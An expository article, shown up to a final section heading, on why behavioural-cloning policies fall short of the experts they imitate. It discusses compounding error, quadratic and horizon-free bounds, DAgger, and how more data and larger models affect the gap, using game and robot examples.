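# Why behavioural cloning falls short of the expert, and whether larger models and more data close the gap

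## What is behavioural cloning, and what counts as matching the expert?

Behavioural cloning trains a model on recordings of an expert doing a task. The model learns to predict the expert's next action from what the expert had observed up to that point. The trained model, called a clone, then acts by itself. The expert can be a person, another trained agent or a hand-written program, and need not be especially good. Cloning needs recordings but no reward signal or trial and error, which largely explains its popularity. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* that the Go program AlphaGo started by imitating human games. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe cloning and imitation as the main basis of modern large-scale robot control.

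But clones often do the task much worse than the expert, sometimes even when they predict its actions almost perfectly. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a small network to copy a planning program that flew a simulated drone through forests, using about 5.5 million frames of flight. On 5,000 frames held back from training, the clone's velocity command differed from the expert's by a median of 0.02 metres per second, and it chose the same type of manoeuvre 98.0% of the time. When Lee had the clone fly 60 missions, it completed none of them. About half ended in a crash and the rest ran out of time. In situations that a later learned policy had flown into, the clone chose the same type of manoeuvre as the expert only 56.8% of the time.

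### The training objective

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, based on what the agent has observed so far. Both the expert and the clone have one. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, a demonstration is the record of the expert's observations and actions during an episode, and the horizon H is the number of decisions in an episode. Horizons vary widely. The models in *Where to Look* (2026), which explore a scene to find a target viewpoint, make roughly 30 decisions per episode. In the dungeon game NetHack, the rule-based program AutoAscend makes a median of 28,181, according to *Dungeons and Data* (2022). A rollout is a run in which the clone acts by itself, and its return is the total score the clone collects during that run.

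Training consists of minimising one quantity:

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a | h)]

Here a is the action the expert took at a recorded moment, and h is the history available to the clone at that moment, which may be just the current screen or may include some or all of what came before. The model's adjustable parameters are θ, π_θ(a | h) is the probability the clone gives to the expert's action, and E averages over the recorded decisions. The log loss for a decision is minus the logarithm of π_θ(a | h), so confident mistakes incur a large loss. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

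A perfect clone reaches an L(θ) of zero if h fully determines the expert's action. If the expert sometimes picks at random, or acts on something that h leaves out, even the best possible model can't be certain what the expert will do, so its loss stays above zero. Clones that output continuous commands, like Lee's drone, use other loss functions but are otherwise trained the same way.

L(θ) includes neither the score nor anything else that happens after the clone acts. Every h in the training data comes from the expert's play, but in a rollout the clone's actions help determine what it observes next. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) calls this a closed-loop process in robots, and the term also applies to a game.

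### Three standards of success

The weakest sense of "matching the expert" is agreement on held-out data, meaning recordings the clone did not train on. It can be measured by how often the clone picks the expert's action or by how low its log loss is, and neither requires running the game.

Matching the expert's average return is a different standard, and usually the one people want. Tuyls and colleagues say that in imitation learning "we almost never care directly about" the loss, and that the average return is what matters.

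Under the strictest standard, the clone must produce the same distribution of whole trajectories as the expert, reaching the same situations in the same order and equally often. This guarantees equal return, because the return is a function of the trajectory. But two policies can earn the same return with different trajectories, as when one drone always passes trees on the left and another always passes them on the right.

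Clones can miss this last standard by a wide margin. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a tabletop game, the clone's peg ends up along the walls of the board, where the expert's does not go. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) compared how far student and teacher strayed from the training data in air hockey. At the 95th percentile, the student's distance was 16.8 times the teacher's.

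A clone that agreed perfectly with the expert would meet all of these standards. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response, and the environment is the same for the clone and the expert. A clone with the expert's information and exactly the expert's probabilities, in every situation the expert can reach, would therefore produce the expert's trajectories and earn the expert's return. Real clones agree with the expert in almost all situations, but an average over decisions doesn't show where they differ.

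A clone can match most of the expert's decisions and still score zero, as a made-up running game shows. An episode lasts 1,000 decisions. The expert jumps on 68 of them, once per obstacle, and waits on the other 932. It earns a point for each obstacle it clears. A clone that always waits agrees with the expert on 93.2% of held-out decisions, but it runs into the first obstacle and scores 0 out of 68. The log loss is only a little more informative. A clone that always gives "wait" a probability of 0.932, whatever is on the screen, has learned nothing about when to jump, yet its average loss is 0.25, well below the 0.69 of a coin toss.

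The proportions in that example are real. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Apprentice*, wrote programs to play nine browser games, and 93.2% of the steps they recorded were waiting steps. These program experts succeeded in 93.0% of runs, while a clone that learned from the actions alone succeeded in 23.1%. The clone's results varied widely by game. It nearly equalled the expert on Chrome Dino (72.5% against 74.4%) but failed every run of Doodle Jump and Temple Run 2, two games in which the expert had a perfect record.

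Some mistakes also do more harm than others, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing which disagreements matter. Suppose a clone agrees with its expert 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error ends the run. It then survives 100 decisions with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Most tasks allow more room for error. *Where to Look* reports a model that matched the expert's action on 72.1% of steps and succeeded in 9.4% of episodes. (The model is closely related to a clone but not a pure one, because its last training stage rewarded it for matching the expert at each step.) Under the same assumptions, a 72.1% match rate would give a success rate of about 1 in 18,000 over 30 decisions. Many of the mismatches must therefore have been harmless or recoverable. One possible reason is that a recorded action may be only one of several valid ones, as *WorldToken*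 (2026) notes for robot manipulation.

### Measuring the gap

Raw scores do not compare across games, so it helps to rescale them:

normalised gap = (expert return − clone return) / (expert return − random return)

"Random return" is the average score of an agent that picks its actions at random. A gap of 0 means that the clone scores as well as the expert, and a gap of 1 means that it does no better than random play. The gap exceeds 1 if the clone scores worse than random play, and it is negative if the clone beats the expert. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses the same rescaling. The gap compares only returns, so a clone with a gap of 0 may still play differently from the expert.

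Single-player games are a strict test of behavioural cloning. The rules are fixed, the game provides the score, and no opponent's strength or style can explain a bad result. When the expert is a program, researchers can also get more demonstrations by running it for longer. *Dungeons and Data* collected over 3 billion transitions from 100,000 AutoAscend episodes, and Tuyls and colleagues later extended this to about 55 billion.

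The puzzle game 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles on a four-by-four board, is about as simple as such a test gets, because the whole board is visible and there are at most four moves. Kondo (2020), in *Training CNN Players Considering Board Symmetry in Game 2048*, trained networks on 600 million positions from a program that averages about 460,000 points. One five-layer network averaged 86,203 points. It chose the program's move 75.8% of the time, though this was measured on positions it had just trained on and may overstate the agreement. Random play scores more than zero, so the normalised gap is at least 0.81. The network reached this score by voting over all eight rotations and reflections of each board, and without the vote it averaged 24,105. An earlier paper by Kondo and Matsuzaki (2019), *Playing Game 2048 with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Trained by Supervised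 Learning*, reports a best average of 93,830. The best network in Kondo's thesis, a larger one, reached 119,637, still about a quarter of the expert's score.

### Early evidence from twelve video games

*Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020) is the broadest early survey of the gap, and it used human experts. It trained clones on five Atari games, two scenarios of the shooter Doom and six modern PC games. Each clone received only a low-resolution version of the current screen image and predicted which buttons the human was pressing. The last column below applies the formula above to the paper's scores.

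| Game | Random | Human | Best clone | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 162.9 | 23,464.0 | 9,691.6 | 0.59 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 4,740.2 | 1,812.1 | 0.62 |
| Doom: Health Gathering | 3.1 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 0.65 |
| Space Invaders | 158.8 | 1,775.9 | 564.9 | 0.75 |
| BeamNG.drive | 27.8 | 3,525 | 477.1 | 0.87 |
| Doom: Deathmatch | 2.5 | 93.1 | 13.1 | 0.88 |
| Binding of Isaac: Rebirth | 287.6 | 2,045.8 | 463.4 | 0.90 |
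| Ms. Pac-Man | 173.3 | 12,902.5 | 811.7 | 0.95 |
| Super Hexagon | 3.3 | 112.5 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Boson X | 0 | 170.7 | 2.4 | 0.99 |
| Crypt of the NecroDancer | 0 | 440.4 | under 5 | 0.99 |
| Downwell | 92 | 1,054.8 | 81.2 | 1.01 |
| Video Pinball | 22,622.4 | 34,880.1 | 21,715.0 | 1.07 |

No clone closed half of the gap, and two did worse than random play. The Atari and Doom results are the best across several versions of the training data, so the typical clone did worse. However, the human scores for Atari average only the episodes above the 95th percentile, which makes the gap look larger. The Ms. Pac-Man clone learned from everyone's play, so some of its gap reflects mediocre demonstrations rather than bad copying.

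Data quality sometimes mattered a great deal. On Q*bert, training on only the top 5% of episodes raised the clone's score from barely above random to over 20% of the human score. Shifting every recorded action five frames earlier, about 83 milliseconds, helped further, because people react late and the recording pairs their actions with the wrong images. The amount of data sometimes mattered surprisingly little. A clone trained on the two best Ms. Pac-Man episodes scored 515, while one trained on a dataset a hundred times larger scored 774. The training loss kept falling long after the score had stopped improving.

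Kanervisto and colleagues worked before the scaling studies, with a small network (three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer) and, for the modern games, about an hour of play per game. Their results show that the gap was large and widespread, but not whether a bigger model with far more data would have closed it. The problem still appears in later work. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, drew on a corpus of 474.7 hours of human Quake play, and the clone finished the first level in 0 of 40 attempts. This result doesn't settle whether scale would help either, because the policy had 11 million trainable parameters and training sampled only about 3% of the available windows.

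### Candidate explanations, and what scale could fix

Several explanations are in play, and more than one can be true of the same clone.

- Compounding error: one mistake takes the clone into situations that the expert never visited, where further mistakes are more likely.
- Too few demonstrations: the recordings may cover too little of the task, although Park and Levine gave clones an endless stream of fresh demonstrations on two simulated robot tasks, and those that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely.
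- Misspecification: the model class may contain no policy equal to the expert, for instance because the network is too small.
- Partial observability: the expert may act on facts that the clone cannot observe, as when the programs of Zhou and colleagues read the game's internal state while the clone saw screenshots.
- Causal confusion: the clone may rely on a cue that accompanies the expert's action without causing it, as Lee's drone did when it simply repeated its last command.

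A larger model helps when the network is too small, and more data helps when there are too few demonstrations, but neither supplies observations missing from the clone's input. The effect of scale on compounding error and misleading cues is harder to predict from first principles, so researchers have measured it, and they usually report the result as a power law.

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^b, where x might be the amount of computation and y the loss. Multiplying x by ten always multiplies y by the same factor. If b = −0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in x halves the loss. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, which makes it tempting to extend beyond the data. Researchers often add a constant, giving y = a·x^b + c. When b is negative, c is the level y approaches as x grows but never gets below.

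The compute budget is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used for training. Tuyls and colleagues approximate it for their NetHack transformers as 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training samples. With a fixed budget, a larger model must therefore train on fewer samples. The largest budget in their main set of experiments, 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on about 8 billion samples, or one with 10 million parameters on about 83 billion.

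## How do small mistakes compound?

Compounding error comes from distribution shift, the difference between the situations the expert visited and those the clone reaches by its own actions. The problem is about as old as behavioural cloning. Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn images of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction. On new drawn images, the network was within two units of the correct direction on a 45-unit scale about 90% of the time. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

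The drawn images showed the road from many positions and angles, including the view from a badly placed van. Pomerleau warned that recordings of a human driver would lack such views, because a good driver stays in the middle of the road. The network would also need examples of getting back there after a mistake. When he later trained on a human driver, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he used software to create those examples. It shifted each camera image sideways by up to 1.75 metres, making seven extra views on each side, and corrected the steering direction for each view. The network then learned to drive in about five minutes. This method requires knowing how the image and the right action change when the van moves sideways. Those changes are fairly simple to calculate for a road, but few games allow a comparable calculation.

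Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested clones without such help in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game where the kart can fall off a floating track, a linear controller learned to steer from a 25-by-19-pixel image by copying a human. Recording more laps, up to about 20,000 decisions, did not reduce the number of falls, because the human's laps were all very similar. In Super Mario Bros., the clone copied a near-optimal planning program but often got stuck against an obstacle. The program always jumped well before it reached one, so its recordings contained no example of getting unstuck, however many the clone trained on.

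Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, reports that the clone's error on held-out data was close to its training error, so overfitting does not explain the kart's falls. The linear controller's simplicity does not explain them either, because Ross and colleagues trained another linear controller with the expert's corrections, and it eventually stopped falling off.

### The quadratic bound

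Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the clone's loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose that each of the H decisions in an episode earns between 0 and 1 point, and write J for a policy's expected return. Suppose also that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Let ε be the probability that the clone picks a different action, averaged over the situations the expert visits. Then:

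J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ εH²

To see why, imagine that the expert and the clone play the same episode side by side with the same random draws. Until they choose different actions, the clone only meets situations that the expert visits, so the chance that they first differ at step t is at most ε_t, the clone's error rate on the expert's situations at that step. The chance that they ever differ is at most ε_1 + … + ε_H, which equals εH. After they differ, we can't predict how the clone will do from its error rate on the expert's situations, but it can lose at most one point per step, or H points in total. The clone's expected loss is therefore at most εH × H.

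The bound is loose if the clone is equally likely to err at every step. A later mistake leaves fewer steps in which to lose points, and adding up the remaining steps gives εH(H + 1)/2, about half the bound. In general, though, no smaller bound holds for every task.

A three-state example, which Swamy (2026) calls Loop in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, demonstrates this. An episode starts in state s0. One action leads to s1, where the expert spends the rest of the episode, and the other leads to s2, which the expert never visits. Each step ending in s1 earns one point and every other step earns nothing, so the expert earns H points. Suppose a clone chooses wrongly in s0 with probability εH and acts perfectly in s1. It can go wrong at only one of the H decisions the expert faces, so its average error rate on the expert's states is εH/H, or ε. If it lands in s2, it has no data to guide it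 and may keep choosing the wrong action until the episode ends. In that case it loses all H points, and the expected loss is εH × H = εH², which equals the bound.

This clone looks good on held-out data because it errs only on the first of its H decisions, but that decision determines the outcome of the whole episode.

### A worked example

Suppose the expert earns one point per step and the clone errs with probability ε = 0.001 at each step. If the clone earns nothing from its first error onwards, it earns a point at step t only if it has made no errors through step t, which has probability 0.999^t. Adding these probabilities over H steps gives its expected return. The table compares its loss with that of a clone that loses only one point per error.

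| Horizon H | Points lost if the first error ends all earnings | Points lost if each error costs one step | Bound εH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 10 | 100,000 |

The clone is equally accurate in every row. With fatal errors, making the episode ten times longer raises the loss from 4.9 to 368 points, a factor of about 75. Quadratic growth would give a factor of 100, but a clone can't lose more points than are available. At 10,000 steps the bound is useless because it allows a loss ten times the expert's whole return.

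AutoAscend's median NetHack game lasts 28,181 decisions. If every error were fatal, a clone would have to err less than about once in 130,000 decisions to keep 90% of the expert's points over a game that long. Most errors in NetHack are surely not fatal, so this is an extreme case rather than an estimate.

Errors can also compound without being fatal. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous prediction. A mistake therefore corrupts the next input, and the effect lasts until another mistake happens to undo it. By the formula they give, an error rate of one in 1,000 leads to about 284 expected mistakes in a sequence of 1,000 items.

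### Recoverability

The middle columns of the table differ only in what an error costs. Recoverability, written μ, measures the worst such cost if the expert takes over right after the error. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from situation s onwards if the agent takes action a there and the expert makes every later decision. Then:

μ = the largest value of Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a), over all situations s and actions a

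With at most one point per step, μ can't exceed H. It is 1 if an error loses one step's point and the expert can then carry on as before, and it can be as large as H if an error rules out all further points. Ross and colleagues call this quantity u and need it to hold only in situations the learner can reach. Swamy interprets it as roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

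A clone can do badly even when μ is small. If one action in state s2 of Loop leads straight back to s1, the expert would take it and lose a single point, so μ is 1. The clone has never seen s2 and may stay there for the whole episode, so its expected loss can still be εH². In Swamy's other example, Cliff, one wrong step leads to a state that no action can leave, so even the expert could not recover. The clone does equally badly in both, but in Loop it could do better if someone showed it the action that leads back to s1.

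The kart and Mario examples are closer to Loop. The racing game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, and a planner could presumably have freed Mario from most obstacles. The clones had not learned how to recover, even where recovery was possible.

Compounding also depends on how strongly the clone's actions affect what it observes next. In a handwriting task from Ross and colleagues, a model identifies a word's letters in order, using its guess at each letter to help identify the next. That guess is the only part of its input that depends on its own output. A model trained with the correct previous letters identified 83.6% of letters, and training on its own guesses raised this only to 85.5%.

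It is therefore better to treat H as Bagnell suggests, as an effective horizon, meaning how long the consequences of one mistake can last, rather than as a count of decisions. Some recent robot experiments fit that reading. Robot policies often commit to a block of actions at once, a practice called action chunking, and a common explanation for its success is that fewer decisions mean less compounding. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this on 90 simulated manipulation tasks. They had the same trained model make a fresh decision at every step, but from an observation several steps old. It succeeded at least as often as when it executed whole blocks. The benefit therefore did not depend on making fewer decisions, although the study did find that relying on older observations reduces compounding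 error.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own situations

If the clone fails because it reaches situations without labels, an obvious remedy is to label them. Ross and colleagues built their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), on this idea. It is the standard example of interactive imitation, in which the expert labels situations that the learner itself has reached. Its simplest form works as follows.

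1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings, exactly as in behavioural cloning.
2. Let the current policy act by itself and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those situations. These answers serve only as labels, and the learner's own actions still decide what happens in the rollout.
4. Add the newly labelled situations to all the earlier data.
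5. Train a new policy on the combined dataset.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In another version, the expert takes some of the actions during the early rollouts. Otherwise, an early policy may make so many mistakes that it spends its time in situations a better policy would never reach. In the Mario experiment, early policies filled the dataset with scenes of Mario stuck in the same place. Letting the expert act part of the time, with a share that halved each round, got Mario unstuck and made the data more varied, but the final result was only slightly better.

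DAgger's advantage comes from where it measures the error. Let ε′ be the clone's error rate in the situations that it reaches by itself, rather than in those the expert visits. The two can be far apart: Lee's drone clone, for instance, agreed with the expert much less often away from the expert's own flights. If a policy has error rate ε′ on its own situations, Ross and colleagues prove that:

J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ μHε′

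The proof uses episodes in which the clone makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. The return is the expert's when t = 0 and the clone's when t = H. Increasing t by one changes who makes a single decision, in a situation the clone has reached by itself, and the expert still makes all the decisions after it. This doesn't change the return if the two agree on that decision, and lowers it by at most μ if they don't. With an average disagreement rate of ε′, the H changes together lower the return by at most μHε′.

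The earlier bound comes from the same kind of sum, with the expert and the clone swapped. Swamy derives both bounds from the performance difference lemma, an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. If the situations come from the expert's episodes, the harm from each error depends on how well the clone would continue afterwards. When the clone trains on those situations alone, the only limit on that harm is H. If the situations come from the clone's own rollouts, the harm depends on how well the expert would continue, and μ limits it.

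To produce a policy with a small ε′, DAgger must collect new labels each round, because each new policy behaves differently and reaches different situations. Each round measures how well the current policy predicts the expert in the situations it reaches, and the next policy trains on the expert's labels from every round so far. If the loss is strongly convex, then over many rounds the policies' average error, each measured on its own round, approaches ε_N, the error that the best single policy would have had on all N rounds together. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so at least one has an error of about ε_N on its own situations. With enough rounds (roughly in proportion to μH) and unlimited rollouts in each, that policy's gap to the expert is at most μHε_N plus a constant.

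This guarantee is weak if ε_N is large, which it will be unless the model class contains a policy that predicts the expert well in all the situations collected, including odd ones from early rounds. The guarantee also assumes a convexity condition that neural networks generally don't meet, although Bagnell argues from practical results that the method often works without it. Finally, the expert must be available to answer questions, which is easy for a program but demanding for a person.

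Even when all the conditions hold, μ decides how much DAgger can help. Kakade and Sun compare the extremes in their lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning*. If mistakes are easy to recover from, DAgger's bound is much better than that of behavioural cloning. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, μ is about H and DAgger's bound is quadratic, like that of behavioural cloning. The expert's corrections then don't improve the guarantee, because even the expert can't recover from such a mistake. These worst-case bounds don't show how well interactive correction works in trials.

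### What compounding means for scaling

Both bounds have the same form:

gap ≤ C(H) × ε

Here ε is the single-step error rate, measured in the situations the bound requires, and C(H) is a multiplier for how much harm an error can do over an episode of H steps. C(H) is H² in the worst case for behavioural cloning, and μH for a policy with a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Later theory removes the square for cloning under certain conditions by measuring error with log loss. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the multiplier can instead grow exponentially with H.

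"Mistakes compound" and "there are too few demonstrations" are therefore compatible explanations, because they describe two factors of the same product. When mistakes compound harshly, C(H) is large, so each remaining error widens the gap more. More demonstrations don't change C(H), but they can reduce ε, and if ε goes to zero, so does the gap.

If the expert is deterministic and the clone samples its actions from its predicted probabilities, the expected log loss on new expert data is an upper limit on ε. This is because a clone that gives the expert's action probability p picks a different action with probability 1 − p, which is never larger than −log p. Reducing the expected log loss to zero would therefore close the gap. But with a loss of 0.01 and a horizon of 100, the quadratic bound still allows a gap of 100 points, which is the most the expert can score.

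Suppose ε follows a power law in the number of demonstrations n, so that ε = a·n^(−b). The bound then becomes C(H)·a·n^(−b). Compounding raises the bound but doesn't change the exponent b, so each doubling of the data reduces the bound by the same percentage on a long task as on a short one. Reaching a given gap on the long task can still take much more data. If C(H) is H², making the task ten times longer requires an ε that is 100 times smaller. With b = 1 that takes 100 times as many demonstrations, and with b = 0.5 it takes 10,000 times as many.

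These are upper bounds, so a real clone may do much better. Its return also may not improve as smoothly as ε, because errors on a few crucial decisions can persist while the average error falls.

More data also stops helping once ε stops falling, which is probably what happened to the kart. Its held-out error was already close to its training error, so more laps of the same kind would have done little to improve a linear controller. The controller still made some errors, and the lack of recovery examples made them serious. A larger network might have copied the human more closely and lowered ε further. But if ε approaches a floor c above zero, the bound never falls below C(H) × c, no matter how many demonstrations the expert supplies.

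## Could the gap be only a shortage of demonstrations?

In principle, a shortage of demonstrations could explain the whole gap. If a clone did exactly what the expert did in every situation it had seen, and guessed in all the others, it would make errors only in situations missing from the demonstrations. Those errors would disappear once there were enough demonstrations.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on how rare the situations are. If a situation comes up in one episode in 1,000, the chance that it is missing from n independent demonstrations is 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.37 for 1,000 demonstrations and under 0.01 for 5,000. One missing situation hardly matters, because the clone will rarely meet it either, but a game can contain many rare situations. If there are 300, about 110 will be missing from 1,000 demonstrations, and the clone will meet at least one of those in roughly one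 rollout in ten. With 5,000 demonstrations, only about two will be missing, and the clone will meet one in roughly one rollout in 500.

The number of episodes matters more here than the number of decisions. A situation that arises in one game in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in the 100,000 recorded AutoAscend games, even though those games contain billions of transitions.

### Counting states

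In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved results on this question for tasks with a finite number of states, S. Their clone keeps a separate table for each step of the episode, so it learns nothing about a state at step 6 from seeing the expert in the same state at step 5.

Take a state that the expert visits at a given step with probability p. It causes an error only if all n demonstrations lack it and it then comes up, which has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ. This is largest when p is about 1/n, and it never exceeds about 0.37/n. Much commoner states are almost certainly in the data, and much rarer ones almost never come up. The S states together therefore give an error rate of at most about 0.37·S/n. The paper proves a slightly looser figure, (4/9)·S/n, and puts it into the quadratic bound:

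J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ (4/9) · S·H²/n

With 1,000 states and 100 decisions per episode, it takes about 444,000 demonstrations to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points out of 100.

No method can improve on S·H²/n by more than a constant factor in every task. In the example that proves this, the expert's action always leads to a randomly drawn state, and any other action leads to a dead end that gives no reward for the rest of the episode. All but one of the states outside the dead end have probability 1/(n + 1), so the demonstrations miss each of them about 37% of the time. Querying the expert during the learner's own rollouts doesn't help, because the expert's answers in the dead end teach the learner nothing useful.

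This result is stronger than the one from the Loop example. One demonstration of Loop shows the right action in both states the expert visits, so a clone that copied it perfectly would do as well as the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues make the same point about Ross and Bagnell's original example. Such examples prove that a clone with a given error rate can do very badly, but not that a clone trained on the demonstrations must have that error rate.

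Part of the H² arises because the learner doesn't know how the environment responds to its actions. If it knows this exactly, it can copy the expert where it has data and, elsewhere, choose actions that make its trajectories resemble a held-back half of the demonstrations. The bound then improves to a multiple of S·H^1.5/n. It can't fall below a multiple of S·H/n, because an episode may start in a state that no demonstration included, where the learner still can't tell which action earns points.

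### Why a long tail slows learning

Most games have far more states than anyone could record, so S/n is of little use for them. What matters then is how quickly the frequencies fall from common situations to rare ones. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied the simplest possible learner, which memorises every item it has seen and fails on every new one. If item k has probability θ_k, the expected error after n examples is:

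E(n) = Σ θ_k(1 − θ_k)ⁿ

Suppose the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to 1/k². After n examples, the learner has probably seen the situations with frequencies above about 1/n, which are roughly the first √n. The total frequency of the remaining situations is the sum of 1/k² beyond k = √n, or about 1/√n. A more careful calculation, with the frequencies scaled to add up to one, gives 0.69/√n. The table compares this with a task that has 1,000 equally common situations.

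| Examples n | Unseen share, 1,000 equally common situations | Unseen share, frequencies proportional to 1/k² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.69% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.22% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.07% |

The long-tailed task is easier at first, since a few situations make up most of it, but later progress is slow. Each tenfold reduction in the unseen share takes 100 times as many examples. When situations are equally common, by contrast, the error falls exponentially once there are well over 1,000 examples.

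Hutter finds that when frequencies are proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 1, the error falls as n^(−1/2), as in the table. With α = 0.1, it falls only as about n^(−0.09), so halving it takes roughly 2,000 times the data.

Hutter counts every new item as one error, but in a game, mistakes in some unseen situations do more harm than in others. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) therefore models an item's frequency separately from its contribution to the error. If the frequency of item k falls as k^(−ζ) and its contribution as k^(−β), the error falls as n^(−(β−1)/ζ). If both exponents are 2, this gives n^(−1/2) again. If β is 1.5 and ζ stays at 2, rarer situations add more error each time they occur. The error then falls only as n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times the data.

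A neural network doesn't memorise screens one by one, so a "situation" has to mean a group of screens that the network treats alike. The formulas show that a shortage of rare cases can produce a power law, but they can't be used to predict its exponent for a particular game, because it is hard to measure how common these groups are in a real game.

An unseen situation doesn't always lower the clone's score, either. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives an extreme example where every question has two possible answers and both earn full marks. For any number of demonstrations, there is a distribution of questions on which the learner can't predict which answer the demonstrator would choose. On that distribution, the clone's held-out error stays high even though its return is perfect.

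### A bound without the extra factor of H

The S·H²/n result suggests that long tasks need far more demonstrations than short ones. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this often isn't so. Their analysis covers any set of policies, including those a neural network can represent, rather than only tables of states. For a deterministic expert and a clone trained with log loss, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

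J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

- R is the most that an episode can pay in total, with returns running from 0 to R.
- Π is the model class, meaning the set of policies that training can choose from, and |Π| is the number of policies in it.
- n is the number of demonstrations, counted in whole episodes.
- δ is the chance that the demonstrations are so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

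The result depends on realisability, the assumption that Π contains the expert's own policy.

For a class of a million policies and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 140R/n. So 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most 1% of R, whether an episode lasts 100 decisions or 100,000. The older analysis gives a bound of R·H·log|Π|/n, up to a constant, which makes it larger by a factor of H.

The simplest case shows what happens to that factor. Suppose every policy in Π is deterministic, and training picks one that agrees with every recorded decision. For any policy in Π, let ρ be the probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode.

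1. A candidate shows no disagreement in n demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn).
2. There are |Π| candidates, so the chance that any candidate with a disagreement probability of ρ or more survives is at most |Π|·e^(−ρn).
3. Setting this chance equal to δ gives ρ = log(|Π|/δ)/n. With probability 1 − δ, the chosen clone therefore disagrees with the expert in at most that share of episodes.
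4. As in the side-by-side argument for the quadratic bound, the clone loses nothing before the first disagreement and at most R after it. The gap is therefore at most R·ρ.

This argument does not count single steps, so it does not involve H. It also needs no correction for distribution shift. The expert's and the clone's episodes are identical until the first disagreement, so the probability that the two ever disagree is the same whether the expert or the clone is acting.

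The older argument combined two worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose the clone errs in a share ρ of episodes. If it errs at every step of those episodes, its error rate per step is ρ, but it loses at most R in each. If it errs only once in each, on a decision that ruins the episode, it again loses at most R, but its error rate per step is only ρ/H. The quadratic bound assumes both the high error rate of the first case and the high loss per error of the second.

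Log loss suits real clones, which output probabilities and never fit the data perfectly. The environment contributes the same factor to a trajectory's probability under every policy, so minimising log loss on single decisions also fits the distribution of entire trajectories. If training stops short of the best possible loss, the bound grows only by a multiple of R times the shortfall.

But that shortfall is a total over the episode. An excess loss of 0.01 per decision adds up to 10 over 1,000 decisions, which makes the bound useless. A long task still requires a smaller error per decision, as the earlier bounds implied, but Foster and colleagues add that reaching that smaller error need not take more demonstrations.

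### Parameter sharing

Whether it does depends on log|Π|, which can itself grow with H. A policy shares parameters across steps if it applies the same learned rule throughout the episode, as nearly all neural networks do. If it instead has a separate rule for each step, with Π₁ the set of choices for one step, the number of combinations is |Π₁| multiplied by itself H times. Then log|Π| equals H·log|Π₁|, and the factor of H returns. Leaving out constants and δ, the bounds are:

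| | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| An episode pays at most 1 point | log\|Π\| / n | H·log\|Π₁\| / n |
| Each step pays up to 1 point | H·log\|Π\| / n | H²·log\|Π₁\| / n |

Rajaraman and colleagues studied the setting in the bottom right-hand cell, where their clone had to learn a new table at every step. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. In the bottom left-hand cell, the gap in points grows with H, but so does the maximum return, and the gap as a share of that maximum doesn't depend on H.

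The bound is far too loose to estimate how many demonstrations a real network needs. A network with 10 million parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2^160,000,000 settings, so log|Π| could be about 111 million. The bound would then exceed R, and so guarantee nothing, until there were nearly 900 million episodes. It is useful for showing how the guarantee depends on n and H.

### Experts that act at random

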